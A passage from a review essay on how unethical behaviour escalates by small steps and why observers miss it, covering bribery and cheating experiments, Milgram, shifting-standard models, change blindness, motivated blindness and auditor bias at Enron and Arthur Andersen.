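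Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, and nobody has varied them one at a time in a single experiment. A bribery game in which refusing the banquet did not block the vacation would be a good start, as would a cheating task with an explicit choice to cheat at each stage.

No independent team appears to have published a direct replication of either paper by October 2026. The Köbis result has better support because the same team found it in four experiments and the paper earned badges for open data and open materials, so others can check the numbers. Welsh's result also appeared in several tasks. Reeck and Ariely reanalyzed at least two of those datasets, but because they used the same data, their work does not add new evidence that gradual temptation increases cheating.

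### What older research on commitment adds

Long before these experiments, psychologists knew that agreeing to a small request can make people more likely to agree to a larger one. In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Freedman and Fraser telephoned women in California and asked a few questions about the soaps they used at home. Three days later they asked whether five or six men could come into the house for two hours to list every household product. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who heard only the large request. Later reviews found that this "foot-in-the-door effect" is real on average but much smaller than in the 1966 study.

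The usual explanation is consistency. Someone who has helped once comes to see themselves as a person who helps, and acts accordingly. This explanation works well for answering a survey, because the new self-image is flattering. It is less clear that someone who has paid for a corrupt banquet will come to see themselves as a briber. They may prefer to see the banquet as harmless hospitality, which would be harder to believe if they went on to pay for a vacation. Consistency would then push them toward the next step only as long as they could describe both steps in the same innocent way.

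Psychology's best-known series of graded steps comes from *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), in which Milgram had an experimenter order participants to give another person electric shocks for wrong answers. The participants didn't know the shocks were fake. The generator had 30 switches, rising from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps, and 26 of the 40 participants (65%) went to the end. For that many to get through 30 steps, an average of about 98.6% had to continue at each one. The auction players faced only two steps, and many more of them seem to have stopped at one or the other.

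Gilbert (1981), in *Another Look at the Milgram Obedience Studies*, argued that the gradual increase in shocks explained much of the participants' obedience. When each shock is barely stronger than the last, the participant never has a good reason to stop at a particular one. Anyone who refuses to give 165 volts has to explain why 150 was acceptable a minute ago. The points where Milgram's participants stopped fit this argument quite well. Nobody quit before 300 volts, and nine of the 14 who refused did so at 300 or 315, around the time the victim pounded on the wall. The pounding gave them a reason to stop besides the slightly higher voltage.

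Ou, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Do Not Commit Evil Even if It is Small*, likewise suggest that more people might have refused if the orders had jumped from a weak shock to a lethal one. That is plausible, but none of Milgram's variations tested it, since every group ordered to increase the shocks did so by steps. When participants in one variation could choose the level, only one in 40 went to 450 volts, which suggests that the steps were not enough by themselves. The small steps may have helped people obey, but most went up the scale because an experimenter told them to go on. No one gave orders to the students with the envelopes or the players in the auction.

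### Forces that pull the other way

If one wrong act always made the next one easier, the gradual path should win most of the time. Other tendencies work against it.

Moral licensing means feeling freer to do wrong after having done right. Moral cleansing means trying to make up for having done wrong by behaving better. Together they predict that people's behavior swings back and forth around a moral average. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an older version of this idea, moral balance theory, in which people tolerate moderate wrongdoing in themselves but correct their behavior when they stray too far, so they end up neither very good nor very bad.

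Cleansing could explain the auction result, because a player who has given the banquet might feel somewhat guilty and pass up the vacation, while a player in the abrupt condition has nothing to make up for. Cleansing does not explain Welsh's result, because anyone in the gradual group who felt guilty about cheating for 25 cents should have cheated less for $2.50. Licensing explains little in either paper, since the abrupt groups had done nothing beforehand to feel virtuous about.

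Neither tendency is very well established. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*, combined 91 studies and found a fairly small average effect of d = 0.31. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?*, corrected for journals' preference for positive results. One method cut the average to 0.18 and another to about zero. An effect of that size could not produce an odds ratio of 4.82, so if something like cleansing is at work in the auction, it must be stronger there than licensing is elsewhere.

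Consistency pushes people in the opposite direction from both. Whether a first wrong leads to more of the same or to a correction may depend on whether the person thinks of it as a wrong. Someone who thinks the first act was fine can repeat it in good conscience, while someone who feels bad about it may try to make up for it. The players in the auction knew that bribery was wrong, and this may be why the first step held them back, but nobody measured their guilt between the two steps.

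### Cheating at the end

In several experiments, researchers give people the same chance to cheat repeatedly and check whether cheating increases. In a widely cited brain-scanning study, lies grew over a series of rounds. But a rise in the last rounds may have nothing to do with small steps. Effron, Bryan and Murnighan found in *Cheating at the End to Avoid Regret* (2015) that people cheat more, and by larger amounts, when they believe they have reached their last opportunity. They attributed this mainly to fear of regretting a missed chance, an explanation their evidence favored over a slippery slope.

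People may cheat more in a final round because it is their last chance, which complicates any design that treats that round as the test. In Welsh's math task every group reached the last round, so a last-chance effect alone should have raised cheating equally in all groups and left the difference between them intact. The effect is a serious problem for studies that track only one group, because it could produce a rise in cheating that looks like gradual escalation.

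Wu and colleagues thought that differences in payment might explain why only some studies find that lying rises. The brain-scanning study paid people for one randomly chosen round, whereas Effron and colleagues paid for all of them. Wu and colleagues had 76 students report the first roll of a virtual die in each of 20 rounds, with higher numbers earning more. Half were paid for one random round, and their lying rose over the session. The other half were paid for every round, and their lying rose and then fell, perhaps because they decided at some point that they had earned enough.

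Wu and colleagues' curve fitting is flawed because they forced each curve to start from zero lying before the first round, which creates an early rise whatever people did. A separate analysis without the curves also found that the pattern over rounds differed between the two groups, so the difference probably doesn't come only from the fitting. The rest of the paper is about having enough. Among people paid for every round, lying kept increasing when they were dissatisfied with their pay but not when they were satisfied.

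Other results also differ on whether dishonesty rises or falls over time. In the first experiment of *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, which paid participants for every correct trial, dishonesty tended to decline, and the researchers suspected that participants had adjusted to the reward. In *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty*, pairs sat face to face, and more participants became dishonest as they kept working together. Neither study compared a gradual path with an abrupt one, but they do show that repeated opportunities to cheat don't reliably make people more dishonest, and that payment and working with others both affect the trend.

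### From occasional to constant cheating

Reeck and Ariely asked what happens to people who cheat repeatedly when the temptation stays the same. In their first experiment, 36 students saw 100 patterns of dots for a second each and said which side had more. One answer paid 5 cents and the other half a cent, whether or not it was correct. On patterns where the better-paid side had fewer dots, students wrongly chose it 9% of the time before any money was at stake and 51% of the time once it was. By the end of the session, more than half of the students were giving the better-paid answer every time.

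The students who switched to constant cheating did so at very different points, from the 3rd trial to the 89th. Before switching, they had cheated on 29% of their opportunities, against 23% for the others, a difference well within chance. This looks more like a sudden change than a gradual escalation. But in the second experiment, the 15 of 78 people who switched had already been cheating on 47% of their opportunities, compared with 18% for everyone else.

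The definition of constant cheating is also loose. It requires only that someone give the better-paid answer throughout the last 10% of the trials that tempt people to lie, which was about five trials in the first experiment. Someone who lied at a steady rate of 80% would lie on all five about a third of the time, so some of the people counted as switching may have been steady, heavy cheaters. Reeck and Ariely point out that people answered faster after the switch, in about 0.4 seconds instead of 0.7, and take this as a sign that they had stopped thinking about each answer. Practice could also have made them faster.

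Reeck and Ariely then went back to three older datasets. In one, a rigged slot machine made some people lose $2.50 and others win $2.50 before each of four rounds of the dots task. By the fourth round, 66% of the losers were cheating constantly, compared with 26% of the winners. Temptation did not grow between rounds, so feeling cheated can apparently lead people to cheat more, as small steps are supposed to.

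The only comparison of gradual and abrupt paths came from Welsh's dots data. In the gradual group, 26.1% of people cheated constantly, compared with 6.5% of the abrupt group (about 12 people versus 3). The difference is statistically significant, and Reeck and Ariely report the same finding in a second Welsh dataset with 207 people. However, the gradual group had chances to cheat throughout the task, while the abrupt group could start only in the last five rounds. The dots data had no equivalent of the math task's constant group, so the effect of small steps can't be separated here from the effect of more opportunities to cheat.

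People who cheated constantly knew what they were doing, unlike the auditor who can't see that anything has changed. In the third experiment, they rated their own answers as less accurate and less ethical than other participants rated theirs, and they judged constant cheating in general just as harshly. They had also estimated fairly well how many patterns favored the better-paid side.

An interruption may have helped some cheaters stop. In the second experiment, after the paid round, participants could keep the unequal pay or switch to a flat 2.5 cents per answer, which removed any reason to lie. An entirely honest person would earn $3.20 under the unequal pay and $2.50 under the flat rate. Even so, 56% chose the flat rate, including a third of the constant cheaters, and those who chose it stopped favoring one side. Because participants chose for themselves, those who switched may have been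 ready to stop anyway.

The third experiment randomly assigned half of its 79 participants to see their total earnings after every trial. The other half saw how many times they had answered left and right, which made a lopsided record hard to overlook. Of those who saw their earnings, 45% cheated constantly, compared with 10% of those who saw their answer counts.

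## How each step changes the standard for judging the next

The bribery and cheating experiments measured what people did when the steps were gradual, but not why an act would seem less serious after several slightly milder ones. One explanation is that people judge an act against the last ones they accepted, so their standard shifts with their behavior. The auditor in year three would then compare the accounts with year two's rather than with the law.

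The auditor reasons that if what the client did last year was acceptable, something similar or slightly different is acceptable this year. This is the induction mechanism, which comes from *Ethical Fading* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 2004). The paper counts the slippery slope among four things that help people deceive themselves about the moral side of a decision. Gino and Bazerman gave the induction mechanism as their first reason for expecting the auditor to sign.

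Assuming that a slight difference never matters does little harm once but a great deal when someone relies on it every year. The old puzzle about a heap of sand rests on a similar assumption, that removing one grain always leaves a heap. An auditor can go from approving clean accounts to approving fraud this way without making any single judgment that looks unreasonable. Relying on precedent can still be sensible when a standard is vague, because what a careful person accepted last time is evidence of what the standard allows.

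Gino and Bazerman compared induction to routinization, in which a practice comes to seem ordinary because people keep doing it. Routinization could make an unethical act acceptable even if the act never got worse, while induction depends on each act resembling the one before. They admitted that the work they drew on offered no empirical evidence for these processes. Their own experiments tested the predicted result but did not directly measure the standard people used to judge each act.

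### A simple model

A simple model, which is an illustration and not a published result, shows what the induction mechanism predicts. An observer has a reference point and objects when a new act differs from it by more than a threshold *T*. After each act, the reference point moves a fraction *a* of the way toward that act, so it stays fixed if *a* is 0 and equals the most recent act if *a* is 1.

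Suppose the act grows by d every round. The observer starts each round with whatever remains of the old gap, plus the new step:

next gap = (1 − a) × gap + d

The gap stops changing when it reaches d/a, because the reference point then rises by a × d/a = d per round, as fast as the act. If the gap starts at zero and each step is no larger than a × T, the gap never exceeds T, so the observer never objects, however far the act climbs.

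The penny-jar experiments used steps of about 40 cents from a starting point of $10, and the rule that an estimate must be within 10% suggests a threshold of $1. The model then gives these gaps:

| Step | Estimate | Gap, fixed reference of $10 | Gap, a = 0.25 | Gap, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.40 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| 2 | $10.80 | $0.80 | $0.70 | $0.60 |
| 3 | $11.20 | $1.20 | $0.93 | $0.70 |
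| 4 | $11.60 | $1.60 | $1.09 | $0.75 |
| 5 | $12.00 | $2.00 | $1.22 | $0.78 |
| 10 | $14.00 | $4.00 | $1.51 | $0.80 |

An observer with a fixed reference objects when the estimate reaches $11.20. With a = 0.25, the gap between the estimate and the reference grows toward $1.60, and the observer objects one step later, at $11.60. With a = 0.5, the gap levels off at $0.80, so the observer never objects, whether the estimate reaches $14 or $50.

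A sudden jump from $10 to $14 leaves a gap of $4, so every one of these observers objects at once. But if the estimate stays at $14 and a = 0.5, the gap shrinks to $2 in the next round and $1 in the round after that. The gap then no longer exceeds the threshold, and the observers stop objecting. In this model, observers eventually accept the higher estimate even after a sudden jump, so the wrongdoer avoids only the first few objections by taking small steps. In real life, though, one objection may be enough to start an investigation.

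This last prediction depends on whether a rejected act still shifts the observer's reference point. The induction mechanism concerns acts that people accepted. If only accepted acts change the reference point, someone who rejects $14 keeps comparing it with $10 and rejects it every time. The penny-jar results are mixed, since the abrupt group's approvals rose with repetition in Study 1 but hardly at all in Study 4.

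The model could also explain the odd jump in the gradual group's approvals in round 12, when the estimate stopped rising. With a = 0.5, the gap would have halved from $0.80 to $0.40. But the gap would then have kept shrinking, whereas approvals leveled off.

The guesses in Study 2, which rose too little to justify most of the signatures, allow a rough estimate of a. If the reference point is what people think the jar holds, a value around 0.07 reproduces the gradual group's average guess in round 13. An observer with a near 0.07 objects at $11.20, the same step as someone whose standard never moves. So either people's standard for what they would sign moved faster than their beliefs, or they tolerated a gap much larger than $1.

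### Slow changes that people fail to see

Gino and Bazerman based their analogy on a review of research on change blindness, people's failure to see large changes in a scene. In nearly all of that research, a disruption such as a blink or a blank screen hid the change. *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (Simons, Franconeri and Reimer, 2000) reported the first test of slow changes.

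Their viewers watched photographs in which one thing changed over 12 seconds, such as a chimney fading from a house, and then clicked where they thought the change had happened. Other viewers saw the original picture for about 11 seconds, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the altered picture. The researchers also asked people to guess from a single picture what might change, and showed nine people instant swaps with no blank in between.

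| What changed | Instant swap | Gradual, 12 seconds | Across a blank screen | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object appeared or vanished | 97% | 64% | 57% | 16% |
| An object changed color | 92% | 31% | 41% | 20% |

These viewers knew something would change and were looking for it, but still missed more than two-thirds of the slow color changes. Bigger changes were no easier to find. Simons and colleagues attribute the failures to attention, because people could see the change once they were looking at the right spot.

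The penny-jar task is a poor match for change blindness because its approvers knew where to look. Each photograph of a jar had a single estimate under it. An audit with thousands of entries is more like the photographs in change-blindness experiments, where viewers don't know which detail will change.

The comparison with real audits has another weakness. An annual auditor sees one set of accounts and then, a year later, another, which resembles the blank-screen condition whether the client changes them gradually or suddenly. The useful comparison is therefore between gradual changes and changes across a blank screen, and the differences there were small. The difference was within chance for objects and barely significant for colors. But viewers have caught gradual changes in facial expressions only a third as often as changes across a disruption. So there is good evidence that people miss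 slow changes in what they see, but mixed evidence that they would do better if the same change came after a long gap.

One person in a pilot study noticed that the slow changes weren't drawing her attention. She began studying the picture at the start, then keeping her eyes closed until the end. In terms of the model, she had switched to a fixed reference point.

### When clear cases become rare

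*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) gives more direct evidence that ethical standards shift with recent cases. In one of its seven studies, 84 Harvard students played members of a review board that decides whether research on people may go ahead. Each student approved or rejected 240 short proposals, which online raters had already scored for how ethical they were. In an ethical proposal, participants would list cities they would like to visit. In an ambiguous one, they would receive a plant described as an itch remedy that actually caused itching. In an unethical one, they would be asked to lick frozen human feces.

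For half of the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the other half, that share began to fall after the 96th proposal and reached about 4% by the 169th. By the end, the second group was rejecting ambiguous proposals more often than at the start, while the first group's rejection rate for them had not changed.

This fits a moving reference point, since ambiguous proposals stand out more when the truly bad ones are gone. But the students became stricter as wrongdoing grew rarer, whereas on a slippery slope people would have to become more lenient as it grows worse or more common. Only one of the seven studies made the thing being judged more common, and it asked 22 students whether dots on a range from purple to blue were blue. As the share of dots from the blue half rose from 6% to 50%, the students became less likely to call the in-between dots blue. None of the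 seven studies tested whether a growing share of unethical proposals makes reviewers more lenient, although the same materials could be used to do so.

Another dots study compared a gradual fall in the share of blue dots with an abrupt one and found no significant difference in how far the students' judgments shifted. By the last 200 trials, both groups had been seeing the same mix for at least 250 trials. The model predicts this result, because once the reference point has adjusted to the new mix, it no longer matters whether the change was gradual or abrupt.

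The shift was also hard to resist. Levari and colleagues told some students to judge the dots consistently, and offered others a $10 prize for being among the five most consistent. The instruction alone did not reduce the shift, and the prize reduced it by about 30%. Nobody gains by calling a purple dot blue, so self-interest can't explain these results. They suggest that trying to hold a standard steady is not enough when people have only their own memory to check it against.

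Researchers still disagree about exactly what people compare a case with. Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* describes an influential explanation called range-frequency theory, which holds that people judge a case by where it falls between the mildest and most extreme cases they have seen, and by its rank among all the cases they have seen. In a 2022 study by Levari, stretching the range so that ambiguous cases kept their relative position reduced or removed the shift in judgments, which supports the theory.

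Range-frequency theory has trouble explaining slippery slopes. When behavior steadily worsens, each new act is the worst so far, so it is at the top of both the range and the ranking and should stand out. It looks minor only to someone who compares it with the last case or two and no longer considers the earlier ones. Levari's experiments give some support for this kind of short memory, since bias from the previous case and the person's previous answer can account for the size of the shift in judgments.

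Someone who cared only about accuracy would shift the other way, because a borderline proposal is more likely to be fine when unethical proposals become rare. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on a changing mix of two categories, and it shifted this way, missing 39% of the rare category and almost none of the common one. By the same logic, an accurate auditor would grow more suspicious as a client's accounts got worse.

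Replications so far support the color result. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two experiments that reproduced it. Other concepts may behave differently, since Albrecht and Spektor report that judgments of body size shift for women's bodies but apparently not for men's. The ethics result still depends on a single experiment at one university. On FORRT, an open-science site where researchers propose studies to repeat, the page *Prevalence-induced concept change* lists the 2018 paper as a candidate for replication, with collaborators still needed.

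### What the model leaves out

A written rule keeps a standard fixed only if people can apply it without relying on the judgment that is drifting. The approvers in the penny-jar studies had a 10% limit, but they had to judge the contents of the jar themselves. A rule to report every payment over $10,000 is more reliable than a rule to report unusual payments, because people's sense of what is unusual can drift.

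The model also puts all wrongdoing on a single scale, where forging a signature is just a larger amount of optimistic accounting. It can't represent steps that change the kind of act, such as the move from a banquet to a vacation in the bribery game.

The threshold T may reflect reluctance to object as well as the limits of what people can detect. An auditor who would lose a client by speaking up, for example, may need a bigger gap before doing so. In a steady climb, the largest step that escapes objection is a × T, so doubling T has the same effect as doubling a. An auditor whose standard drifts quickly (a = 0.5) and who objects to any gap over $1 will sign every steady climb of up to 50 cents a round. So will an auditor whose standard drifts half as fast but who tolerates gaps of up to $2 to avoid conflict.

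### Telling "did not notice" from "noticed and let it pass"

When estimates climb steadily, approval rates can't distinguish these two auditors, so a researcher needs other evidence. Signal detection theory, a standard method for studying uncertain judgments, separates sensitivity (how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart) from the threshold at which they act. Suppose two observers each approve 60% of inflated estimates. An observer who also approves 65% of honest estimates can barely tell the two kinds apart, while one who approves 99% of honest estimates can tell them apart quite well but still approves many inflated ones.

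Levari and colleagues couldn't calculate these quantities because there is no objectively correct answer to whether a proposal is ethical. The penny-jar task has one, since an estimate is either within 10% or not, but the calculation would need approval rates for honest estimates, which Gino and Bazerman did not report. Even with those rates, a high threshold would not show whether the person knowingly tolerated cheating or sincerely thought that a $14 estimate was close enough.

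Asking people what they noticed helps, but their answers need careful interpretation. Thornton and Fernandez-Duque (2000) pointed out in *An implicit measure of undetected change* that change-blindness studies almost always rely on what people report, and that the visual system might register a change that never reaches awareness. Mitroff, Simons and Franconeri argued for strict criteria for claiming that people have detected a change without awareness. Simons and colleagues asked viewers whether they saw the change, felt that something had changed, or guessed. An auditor could easily be like the viewers who only felt a change, uneasy about the accounts without being able to say why.

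Researchers could test the moving-reference model further by showing observers an honest estimate of $10 after the climb to $14 and paying them for a correct answer. An observer whose standard has moved should see $10 as about $4 too low and may well reject it, while one who noticed the inflation and let it pass will recognize $10 as the right amount and approve it.

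## Motivated blindness: not seeing what it would be costly to see

A moving reference point can mislead even an observer with no stake in the judgment. Auditors usually have a stake, because the client pays them and can replace them. Motivated blindness means failing to see wrongdoing because seeing it would hurt one's own interests. It can happen without a history of small steps, since an auditor with a lucrative new client could overlook fraud in the first set of accounts.

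### How an interest shapes what people find

An auditor who wants a client's revenue figures to be right may begin with the contracts that look soundest and read unclear ones in the client's favor. The auditor may also stop checking as soon as the figures seem fine but continue if they don't.

This last habit can do a lot of damage without any deliberate dishonesty. Suppose revenue is overstated and each check has a 30% chance of missing the error. An auditor who makes one check and accepts the result will pass the accounts 30% of the time. An auditor who accepts a reassuring result at once but checks again after a worrying one, up to three checks in all, will pass them 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). The second auditor has often done more work and may feel more thorough.

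*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) reviews research in which people focus on evidence for the conclusion they want and are more critical of evidence against it, usually without realizing it.

People can also pick the standard that suits them. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a 1979 experiment by Messick and Sentis in which one person had earned $25 for seven hours of work, and participants had to say what a person who worked ten hours should get. Participants who had worked the ten hours themselves said $35.24 on average, while those who had worked seven said $30.29. Paying both workers the same hourly rate would give $35.71, and paying them the same total would give $25. Both rules are defensible, and participants leaned toward the one that favored them.

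### Why small steps help

Standards can shift even when no one has a stake in the change, as in the colored-dots experiments, but shifting standards and motivated blindness should work especially well together when each step is small and ambiguous. If a client invents a fifth of its revenue in one year, no charitable interpretation will make the accounts look right. If it books a few sales a week early, the auditor can call that a question of timing, and will then compare the next year's accounts with these.

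Gradual escalation can also give an auditor a new reason to overlook misconduct. Moore and colleagues describe an auditor who lets a borderline accounting practice pass, overlooks worse ones in the next two years to avoid admitting the mistake, and by the fourth year has joined the client in a cover-up.

This auditor at first wanted to please the client, and later also wanted to protect earlier signatures. A sudden fraud in year four would not have created that second motive. In the early years the auditor did not see what was going on, but by the end the auditor knew and was concealing it. Moore and colleagues offered the example as a hypothesis and did not test it.

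### Taking sides in a lawsuit

Bargaining experiments show most clearly how quickly an interest can affect judgment. Babcock and colleagues gave 49 pairs of business students the same 27 pages about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. One student in each pair played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. They had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without a deal cost each of them $5,000 in legal fees. If they failed, the plaintiff received $30,560, the award a judge had chosen after reading the same pages. Before bargaining, the students guessed the judge's award and could earn a reward for accuracy.

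In the 26 ordinary pairs, plaintiffs guessed about $21,800 higher than defendants on average, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. In the other 23 pairs, the students first read that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then listed the weaknesses in theirs. The average difference between guesses in these pairs was about $4,700, and only one pair failed to settle.

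The instructions told plaintiffs that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and told defendants the opposite, so some students may simply have taken the hint. But in the team's earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

A 1995 experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues suggested that the bias enters while people read. Pairs who learned which side they were on before reading the case settled less often than pairs who learned it afterwards. Both groups had the same interest in winning when they bargained, so the difference had to come from the reading. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. They called the replication a success, although their statistical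 analysis gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect.

In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) report finding the bias in students and also in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) studied 391 law students who argued a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading. He randomly assigned them to represent the government or the defendant, or to act as a justice. Over half of the government's lawyers then predicted that the government would win, compared with under a fifth of the defendant's lawyers, and the justices fell in between. Most had spent 40 minutes or less on the case. Reminding them to answer as neutral observers had no detectable effect, but Spamann tried the reminder in only two of the six semesters, so he could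 have missed a modest benefit.

Spamann calls this "role-induced bias" because it persists after people leave the role and no longer have a motive to distort anything. He thinks it fits better with a tendency to organize a messy case into one coherent story, which makes the other side's story harder to see. If so, "motivated" blindness is a slightly misleading name, and changing how auditors are paid might do little to correct the bias of an auditor who had already learned the facts from the client's point of view.

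In most of these experiments, participants did not have to decide whether someone had done wrong. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an exception, unpublished work by Simon, Stenstrom and Read. Participants investigated a cheating case for either the university or the accused student. They were told to be fair and objective, but their judgments still leaned toward the side they worked for.

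### Do biased advisers believe what they say?

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 professional auditors. Half read that the company in each case had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Auditors working for the company approved the accounting in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The difference is less than half a case per person, but the cases were hypothetical and involved no real clients.

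The setting probably made the auditors more careful than usual. They had all recently joined their firm from Arthur Andersen, which had just collapsed in a scandal, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The experiment doesn't show who was biased, since the company's auditors may have been too lenient or the investor's too strict. The auditors' own valuations also leaned toward the company, but the published statistics for this result conflict. The paper gives a p-value of 0.081, which is not significant, but the test statistic beside it (F = 4.07) corresponds to about 0.046.

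These auditors might have knowingly given the client what it wanted. Two further experiments tested whether partisan advisers believe their own advice. In each, 112 volunteers worked in groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, and an agent for each. After advising their side, the agents privately gave the experimenter their own estimate of the company's value. They earned a $3 bonus if the estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million value chosen by a panel of eight accounting and finance professors. The bonus gave agents who had been exaggerating on purpose a good reason to stop.

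The agents' private estimates remained biased toward their clients. In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. In the second, the averages were $16.5 million and $11.3 million. The private estimates in the first experiment were about as partisan as the agents' public advice, in which buyers' agents had recommended prices between about $9.4 million and $12.6 million and sellers' agents between $16.2 million and $20 million.

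The agents realized that their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. In the first experiment, buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In the second, 57% of agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of that figure, but only 25% were.

Agents on a flat fee were about as biased as those who earned more when their side got a better price. This counts against the idea that people fail to see what it would cost them money to see, but only weakly, because there were only about nine agents for each combination of side and payment scheme. Getting to know the client personally also made no clear difference, but those groups were equally small.

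Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman acknowledged that the agents may have wanted their private estimates to match what they had already said publicly. An auditor who approved last year's accounts is in a similar position.

### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid an unwelcome fact by not looking it up. In a 2007 experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang (*Exploiting moral wiggle room*), a player could take $6 and leave a stranger with $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger with $5. About three-quarters took the $5. In another version, players still chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, but they had to click a button, which was free, to learn which choice was better for the stranger. Almost half never clicked, and generous choices became less common.

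*Ignorance by choice*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this kind. About 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have obtained, and altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points. Some of the 40% may not have bothered to click, but others seem to have wanted an excuse to be selfish. In a summary for other psychologists, Vu suggests that moralizing can make people avoid information more because it threatens their self-image, though she says this needs more systematic testing.

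Someone who chooses not to look usually suspects there is something to see. An auditor who never opens a file may be able to say truthfully that they didn't know what was in it. Better training in spotting fraud wouldn't help that auditor, but it would help one who read the file and honestly misjudged it.

### Seeing and staying silent

The rival explanation is that observers often see wrongdoing but keep quiet because speaking up could harm them. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee reported losing their job, quitting under duress or having their responsibilities significantly changed. The figure may not apply to someone who quietly raises a small concern with a manager, because these employees were named and the alleged frauds were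 major.

People who stand to lose this much have a reason to keep quiet about fraud and also a reason not to look for it, so the size of the loss doesn't settle which explanation is right.

According to Harvard Magazine's *Making Organizations Moral*, Bazerman was due to testify for the U.S. government against the tobacco industry in 2005 when a government lawyer asked him to water down his recommendations. He refused but told nobody, because he was tired and overwhelmed and doubted his impression that the request was corrupt. He went public only after a news report that another expert witness had described similar pressure. He had noticed the request, so he wasn't blind to it, but he hadn't let himself decide whether it was corrupt.

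The explanations make different predictions about what an observer will do when wrongdoing has grown by small steps:

| Explanation | Observer never had a stake | Observer had a stake, then answers privately for accuracy pay |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reference point | Misses the wrongdoing | Misses the wrongdoing |
| Motivated blindness | Sees it | Misses it |
| Knowing silence | Sees it and says so | Reveals it |

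Asking people privately and paying them for accurate answers is therefore the best way to tell whether they failed to notice something or noticed it and kept quiet. The offer of payment has to come after they have formed a view influenced by their interest, as it did for the buyers' and sellers' agents. Paying for accuracy from the start, as the last penny-jar study did, removes the interest before it can bias their judgment.

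The agents' estimates suggest that people fail to see a problem rather than see it and stay silent, but the agents were valuing a company, not watching behavior get gradually worse. No published experiment appears to have shown observers with a stake both gradual and abrupt wrongdoing and then asked them privately what they saw. Making reporting safer would be a less decisive test, because people who knew about wrongdoing would report it, but people who had been avoiding the truth might also start looking.

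### Why auditors can't just try harder

*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) argues that bias causes more bad audits than deliberate corruption does. Moore and colleagues expanded the argument in 2006. Managers influence the choice of the auditor who checks their accounts, and clients are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. Many auditors go on to work for their clients. Accounting firms also sold consulting to the companies they audited, and by 1999 services other than auditing brought in 66% of the major firms' revenue. A large firm can survive losing one client, but the loss may be harder on the partner in charge of the account.

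Legal penalties give auditors a reason to resist pressure from clients, but the penalties are distant and uncertain, while a client's anger is immediate and certain. Moore and colleagues also argue that penalties work poorly against a bias that people don't know they have. When an accountants' representative told regulators in 2000 that "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being", he may have been completely sincere. On this view, good intentions are not enough, and the relationship between auditor and client has to change, for example through compulsory rotation of audit firms.

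The experiments support the claim that effort alone does not reliably prevent bias. Asking the law students to be neutral did not help, and neither did paying the agents for accuracy. But Moore and colleagues go too far in calling independence "virtually impossible" under the existing system. Listing the weaknesses in their own case nearly eliminated the bias among the business students, so a specific procedure may work even if good intentions do not. Evidence from real audits is mixed. Moore and colleagues cite studies in which high consulting fees seem to have biased auditors, and several with contrary findings.

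### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The Enron case made this argument famous. Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in 2001 after revising its past profits downward by $650 million (Moore and colleagues' figure). Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's largest accounting firms. Employees moved between the two companies, which made it easier for auditors to see themselves as the client's colleagues. Moore and colleagues suggest that Andersen came to accept Enron's accounting one step at a time.

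Some people at Andersen did see a problem. Senior people at the firm overruled recommendations on Enron from its Professional Standards Group, an internal group responsible for holding auditors to high standards. Those who overruled the group almost certainly knew it had objected. They may have sincerely thought the specialists were too cautious, as motivated reasoning would lead them to, or they may have known the objections were sound and put the client first.

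In 2002, a jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice over the destruction of Enron documents, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. Neither decision established what Andersen's auditors had believed when they approved Enron's accounts.

Andersen's record with another client, Waste Management, fits deliberate wrongdoing better. Waste Management overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and according to Moore and colleagues, regulators found that Andersen had conspired to hide the accurate figures. Moore and colleagues still think intentional corruption is probably the exception. They point out that investigators who look for an incriminating email will miss unconscious bias, because a biased auditor has no reason to write one. But the lack of such an email isn't evidence of unconscious bias, since a careful fraudster wouldn't write one either.

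### Returns that were too smooth

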